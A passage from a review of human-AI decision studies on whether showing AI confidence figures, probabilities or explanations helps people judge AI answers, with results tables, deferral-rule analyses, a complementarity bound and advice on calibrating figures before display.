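These differences don't necessarily come from the level of detail. The word markings used token probabilities, while the other two displays used figures the model had stated, and the three formats were a heatmap, a diagram and a bar. The researchers argue that each level of detail needs its own method in practice. Their results therefore apply to these three designs and the figures used in them, including any errors. More accurate figures might have helped more.

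### Probabilities compared with explanations

Designers also have to choose between showing a probability and showing an explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, compared these and other kinds of support among 100 science and engineering students in five groups of 20. The students solved ten visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid from eight options. The AI was right on six of them. In a separate experiment, another 80 students in four groups of 20 answered ten logic questions from the US law-school admission test. The AI was again right on six.

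| Shown with the question | Accuracy, visual puzzles | Accuracy, law-school questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.6% | – |
| AI's answer | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and heatmap | 55.0% | – |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | – | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |

Probabilities look best on the visual puzzles, but the differences between the four kinds of AI support are too small to be reliable with groups of this size. Each figure comes from 200 judgements, which gives a standard error of about five points for the difference between two groups, or more if judgements by the same person are correlated. Probabilities lead the AI's answer alone by seven points. According to the abstract, accuracy was significantly higher with probabilities than with explanations, but according to the discussion, adding anything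 to the AI's answer brought no significant gain.

The groups also saw different puzzles. Cohen and colleagues used two AI systems and chose ten puzzles for each kind of support so that the AI would be right on six of them. People who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for those who saw a language model's explanation. This difference may be because the AI's mistakes were easier to notice in the puzzles shown with probabilities.

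The probabilities on the visual puzzles came from an image-recognition network and were not recalibrated. They were often spread across several options. On the law-school questions, ChatGPT-5 gave its own probabilities and frequently assigned a very high one to a wrong answer. People who saw these figures did no better than people who saw only its answer.

Explanations had the clearest benefit on the law-school questions. ChatGPT-5 had briefly explained how each option related to the argument, and readers could compare this with the text of the question. People who saw these explanations accepted 89% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its mistakes. In the engineering-exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, most participants couldn't solve the problems, and explanations did not clearly help them reject errors.

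### Sending a question to the person or the AI

Software can also use confidence to choose between the AI's answer and a person's, for example by taking the AI's answer when its recalibrated confidence is above a threshold and asking a person otherwise. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested several such rules with GPT-5-mini and 420 people. The AI was right on 68.9% of the 952 test questions, and the majority answer of a few people was right on 49.9%.

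The best rules reached 69.3% accuracy, a gain of about four questions. The study was very unlikely to detect a gain this small, since its estimated statistical power was 5.4%. A perfect rule would have reached about 78%, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions.

The researchers blame the confidence figures for failing to identify those questions, but the AI's confidence was low on many of the questions it was likely to get wrong. The AI got 37.7% right on the 122 test questions where its confidence was lowest for their set, and about 73% right on the rest. People got 35.2% of the same 122 questions right, so sending all of them to a person would have slightly reduced the number of right answers. A useful rule has to predict where the person will do better than the AI, and the AI's confidence only helps predict how well the AI will do.

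Three of the four extra right answers came from FACTS Search, a set of factual questions. Participants could use the internet, and a single search could answer each question that they got right and GPT-5-mini got wrong. On the deception transcripts, people and the AI tended to make different mistakes, which is the best situation for combining their answers. But confidence did not indicate which answers were wrong, and the rules produced no gain.

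Showing people more of the AI's output raised their accuracy but did little to help them correct its mistakes. Seeing GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with brief explanations raised people's individual accuracy on the low-confidence questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but the 5.3-point rise on those it had answered incorrectly was not statistically significant.

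Cohen and colleagues calculated what a similar rule would have achieved on their visual puzzles. The rule took the AI's answer when its top probability was more than ten points above the next one, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when the same students decided for themselves. The rule would have kept 95% of the AI's right answers, compared with the 76% that students accepted, but it would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes than the students did. This result comes from 20 people and ten puzzles, and nobody worked under the rule.

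It is harder to benefit from an AI whose accuracy is unknown. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse a person who estimates a quantity and can adjust the estimate towards the AI's. Let *h* be the person's estimate and θ the true value. The person is sure only that the covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth is at least δ, and that the covariance between the AI's errors and their own is at most γ. If the errors follow bell curves, some adjustment is guaranteed to help on average only when

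$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. If the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, γ is zero or negative, and any AI with a known minimum of useful information is good enough. The more the errors go in the same direction, the better the AI or the worse the person must be. Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models tend to go in the same direction in data from forecasting and social science.

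A person who knows how the AI's estimates relate to the truth can use any new information the AI adds, even if the two make similar errors. Testing the AI on questions with known answers provides some of that knowledge, so it helps people decide whether to consult the AI at all, as well as recalibrate its confidence.

### When to show a confidence figure

A developer should first test the figures on questions like the ones users will ask. If the figures are well calibrated and higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the developer has good reason to show them, especially to people who can act on a low one. For example, people in the complementarity study could search for answers to factual questions when GPT-5-mini lacked them.

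If the figures distinguish right answers from wrong ones but are too high or too low, the developer should recalibrate them before showing them. Recalibration reduced GPT-5-mini's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.182 to 0.077 or less. In the photograph experiment, an AI with calibrated average confidence improved people's accuracy more than an overconfident one did. However, none of these studies showed people a language model's figures before and after recalibration, so the benefit to users is uncertain.

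If the figures don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the developer should not show them beside individual answers. For the deception transcripts, telling users once that the model is right about 77% of the time on this kind of task would be just as informative. The developer should also show an answer-free estimate for a set of questions only once, for the whole set. Repeating it beside each answer would wrongly suggest that the model had assessed that answer separately.

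Without known answers to similar questions, the developer can't tell which of these cases applies. It is then better to leave out an untested percentage, since ChatGPT-5's very high figures for wrong answers on the law-school questions did not detectably help users. Word markings based on token probabilities should also be tested with users before release, because the only such markings tested here made people agree with the AI more without making them more accurate.
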